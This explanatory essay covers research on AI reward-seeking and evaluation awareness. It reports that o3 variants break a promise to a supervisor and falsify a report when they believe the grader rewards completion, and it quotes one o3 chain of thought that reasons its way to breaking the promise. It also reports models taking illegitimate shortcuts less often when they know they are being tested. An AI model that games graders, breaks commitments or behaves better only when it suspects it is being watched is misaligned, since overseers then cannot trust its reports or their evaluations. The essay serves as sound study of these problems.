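A chain of thought can mention a grader that has no influence on the answer, since written reasoning is an unreliable account of how a model works. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, a study from Apollo Research and OpenAI, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by changing what a model believed about its grader and seeing whether its behavior changed. They define reward-seeking as the degree to which a model bases its behavior on what it believes its grader rewards. To detect it, they used cases where what the grader rewards supposedly differs from what the model's users or developers want.

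The researchers took versions of o3 from early and late in its capabilities training. They fine-tuned two copies of each on invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos. In one copy's documents, OpenAI's grader rewarded finishing a task by any means, while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. In the other copy's documents, the grader rewarded honesty, while the leadership wanted tasks finished by any means. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but it could finish its programming task only by breaking that promise.

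| Version of o3 | Broke its promise, believing the grader rewards completion | Broke its promise, believing the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

Percentages can hide the size of an effect when they are close to 0 or 100, so for most of their measurements the researchers compare odds. If the two rates are $p$ and $q$, the gap is

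$$\Delta = \log\frac{p}{1-p} - \log\frac{q}{1-q}$$

Believing that the grader rewarded completion roughly doubled the early version's odds of breaking a promise and multiplied the late version's odds by about 68. The late version had broken its promise at nearly the same high rate before reading any of the documents. Believing that the grader wanted honesty made it much more honest, while believing that the leadership wanted honesty made little difference. The pattern was similar in a second test, in which the model could falsify a report.

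In one chain of thought, the late version recalled the leadership's demand for honesty and considered whether the task might be a test of it. It then noted that the grader ran unit tests (small automatic checks of a program), which would fail if the model stopped and admitted it couldn't finish. It concluded that the grader must be rewarding completion, and broke its promise. The researchers picked this example for its clarity, so it isn't typical. Still, the model made a genuine inference about a grader it couldn't see, based on a detail of the task.

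To find out whether the trend was specific to graders, the researchers repeated the procedure with harmless choices, such as single or double quotation marks in a program. They set the grader against users, the leadership and an invented European law, and tested four versions of o3 on 14 sets of tasks. The grader's influence tended to grow during training, but the results changed much less when a conflict didn't involve the grader. If later versions had merely learned the documents better, the gaps in those conflicts should have grown too.

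The documents described what each authority wanted but never showed a model responding. The fine-tuned copies could not have imitated this behavior from the documents, so they must have applied a newly learned fact to a new decision. Because the researchers supplied that fact, the experiment shows that o3 acts on its beliefs about a grader, but not that it can form accurate ones. All the o3 evidence also comes from a single training run, without safety training, and mostly from short programming tasks. The upward trend was weaker and less certain on two of the four main sets.

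*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, November 2026) reports a small experiment using a task that gives a model an incentive to take an illegitimate shortcut. Claude Fable 5.2, a current model, took the shortcut 34% of the time. When the prompt opened by stating that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behavior, the rate fell to 7%. The same statement made almost no difference with the earlier Fable 5.1, with rates of 57% and 53%.

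The result is tentative. It covers a single task, and peralice, who did the work in a couple of days, later withdrew a more dramatic title. The prompt also told Fable 5.2 about the benchmark, so the model had nothing to infer. Training could have taught it to be careful whenever a prompt mentions that someone is measuring its behavior, and that association alone would produce the same drop.

### Memory, habit or a picture of the examiner

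These findings have at least three possible explanations. A model may have a working picture of the examiner, including what the examiner wants to find out and how the scoring is likely to work. It may instead be recalling published benchmarks and the large literature on testing AI. Or reinforcement learning may have given it a habit of thinking about graders because doing so earned rewards.

Some models in Needham and colleagues' study named well-known benchmarks such as MMLU and SWE-bench, and memory best explains how they did it. Memory also explains why o3 might use the name of a safety organization as a general word for tests. Kambhampati's hypothesis would predict such loose associations. But memory alone doesn't explain why o3's metagaming increased during training, because the early and late versions had learned from the same base text and the training in between didn't include alignment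 tests.

The habit explains that increase well. Suppose a programming problem doesn't say what should happen if a list is empty, but one of the grader's checks uses an empty list. A model that reasons about what the grader might check will handle this case more often, so its attempts will score higher on average, and training will reinforce the habit. Højmark and colleagues argue that tracking a grader's preferences should help in many different tasks, which would encourage a model to apply the habit widely. A habit would also appear where it is no use, such as in ordinary conversations, and would often lead to wrong conclusions, and OpenAI observed both of these effects.

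However, a model can have both a habit of asking what the grader wants and an internal representation of the grader. The habit raises reward only if the model's answers are right more often than chance, so training should also improve whatever the model uses to find them. Some evidence suggests that models do represent the grader internally. Højmark and colleagues cite findings by Anthropic that Claude Fable 5 has distinct internal representations for tasks that are easier and harder to cheat on, and that the distinction grew during training. When Anthropic's researchers altered the model's activations to oppose its representation of the grader, its behavior changed and it received lower rewards, so it was using that representation.

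The most reasonable reading combines all three. Text prediction gives a model knowledge of tests and some ability to recognize them, and reinforcement learning makes it use that knowledge more. As a result, the model can infer some things about the examiner, but not reliably. Claude ruled out GAIA, and o3 drew a conclusion from the fact that there were unit tests, but o3 could also recognize an alignment test and still misjudge what it rewarded. By the second standard of understanding, a compact internal model from which many facts follow, this is at best a partial understanding of tests.

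A better experiment would use new tests with unusual, unpublished scoring rules. Each test would have two versions that look alike except for one clue to the scoring rule, and the model would have to predict which of two answers earned the higher mark. Correct predictions in both versions would be hard to explain by memory of existing benchmarks or by a fixed habit. If the model predicted marks by the usual rules every time, that would count against the idea that it works out how each test is scored. Running the experiment before and after reinforcement learning would show whether the training had improved the model's inferences or just made it mention graders more.

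### What happens to the score

Someone who works out how a chemistry exam was written may show considerable intelligence without showing how much chemistry they know. Similarly, a model's inferences about how a test was built can be evidence of understanding and still make its score less informative.

Suppose a model that understands a subject answers a question correctly 80% of the time, and one that doesn't understand it does so 10% of the time. A correct answer is then eight times as likely to come from the model that understands. Now suppose that either model can work out the answer from the design of the test half of the time, without using the subject at all. The ratio becomes

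$$\frac{0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.8}{0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.1} = \frac{0.90}{0.55} \approx 1.6$$

Both models now score higher, but a correct answer says much less about which of them understands the subject.

NIST, the US government's standards institute, argues that a solution that violates the evaluator's intent undermines a measurement whether or not the model understood that it was doing so. It cites a finding by the company Scale AI that models did about 15% worse on some benchmarks when they couldn't reach a website that hosted many of the answers. Finding an answer online may show resourcefulness, but the benchmarks were supposed to measure something else.

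The effect on Claude's BrowseComp score was small. Anthropic found 11 unintended solutions in the run that used several copies of Claude together. When it blocked the sources of the leaked answers and reran those problems, Claude still solved eight. Losing the other three lowered its score from 86.81% to 86.57%. The two striking cases are therefore better evidence about Claude's ability to investigate a test than about the reliability of its score.

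Tests of honesty are more vulnerable, because a model can change its behavior as soon as it suspects a test and doesn't need to find any answers. If a model recognizes the test in a fraction $d$ of runs, the rate of bad behavior that researchers measure is

$$m = d\,m_{\text{aware}} + (1-d)\,m_{\text{unaware}}$$

peralice's figures for Fable 5.2 can illustrate this. Without the extra line, the model cheated in 34% of runs. If it had recognized the test in none of them, 34% would also be its rate when unaware. But if it had recognized the test in half of them and cheated in only 7% of those, it must have cheated in 61% of the rest. The measured rate is the same in both cases, so researchers need to know how often the model recognizes the test and how much that changes its behavior.

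Anthropic reported signs of evaluation awareness connected to a concrete choice in 43% of its audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, up from 36% for Opus 5.5, according to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026). These signs come from the model's internal activations, so they include cases in which the model wrote nothing about a test. But cheema points out that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much this awareness changed the model's behavior, or in which direction. Without that estimate, readers can't tell whether the audits make Mythos 5.2 look better than it is.
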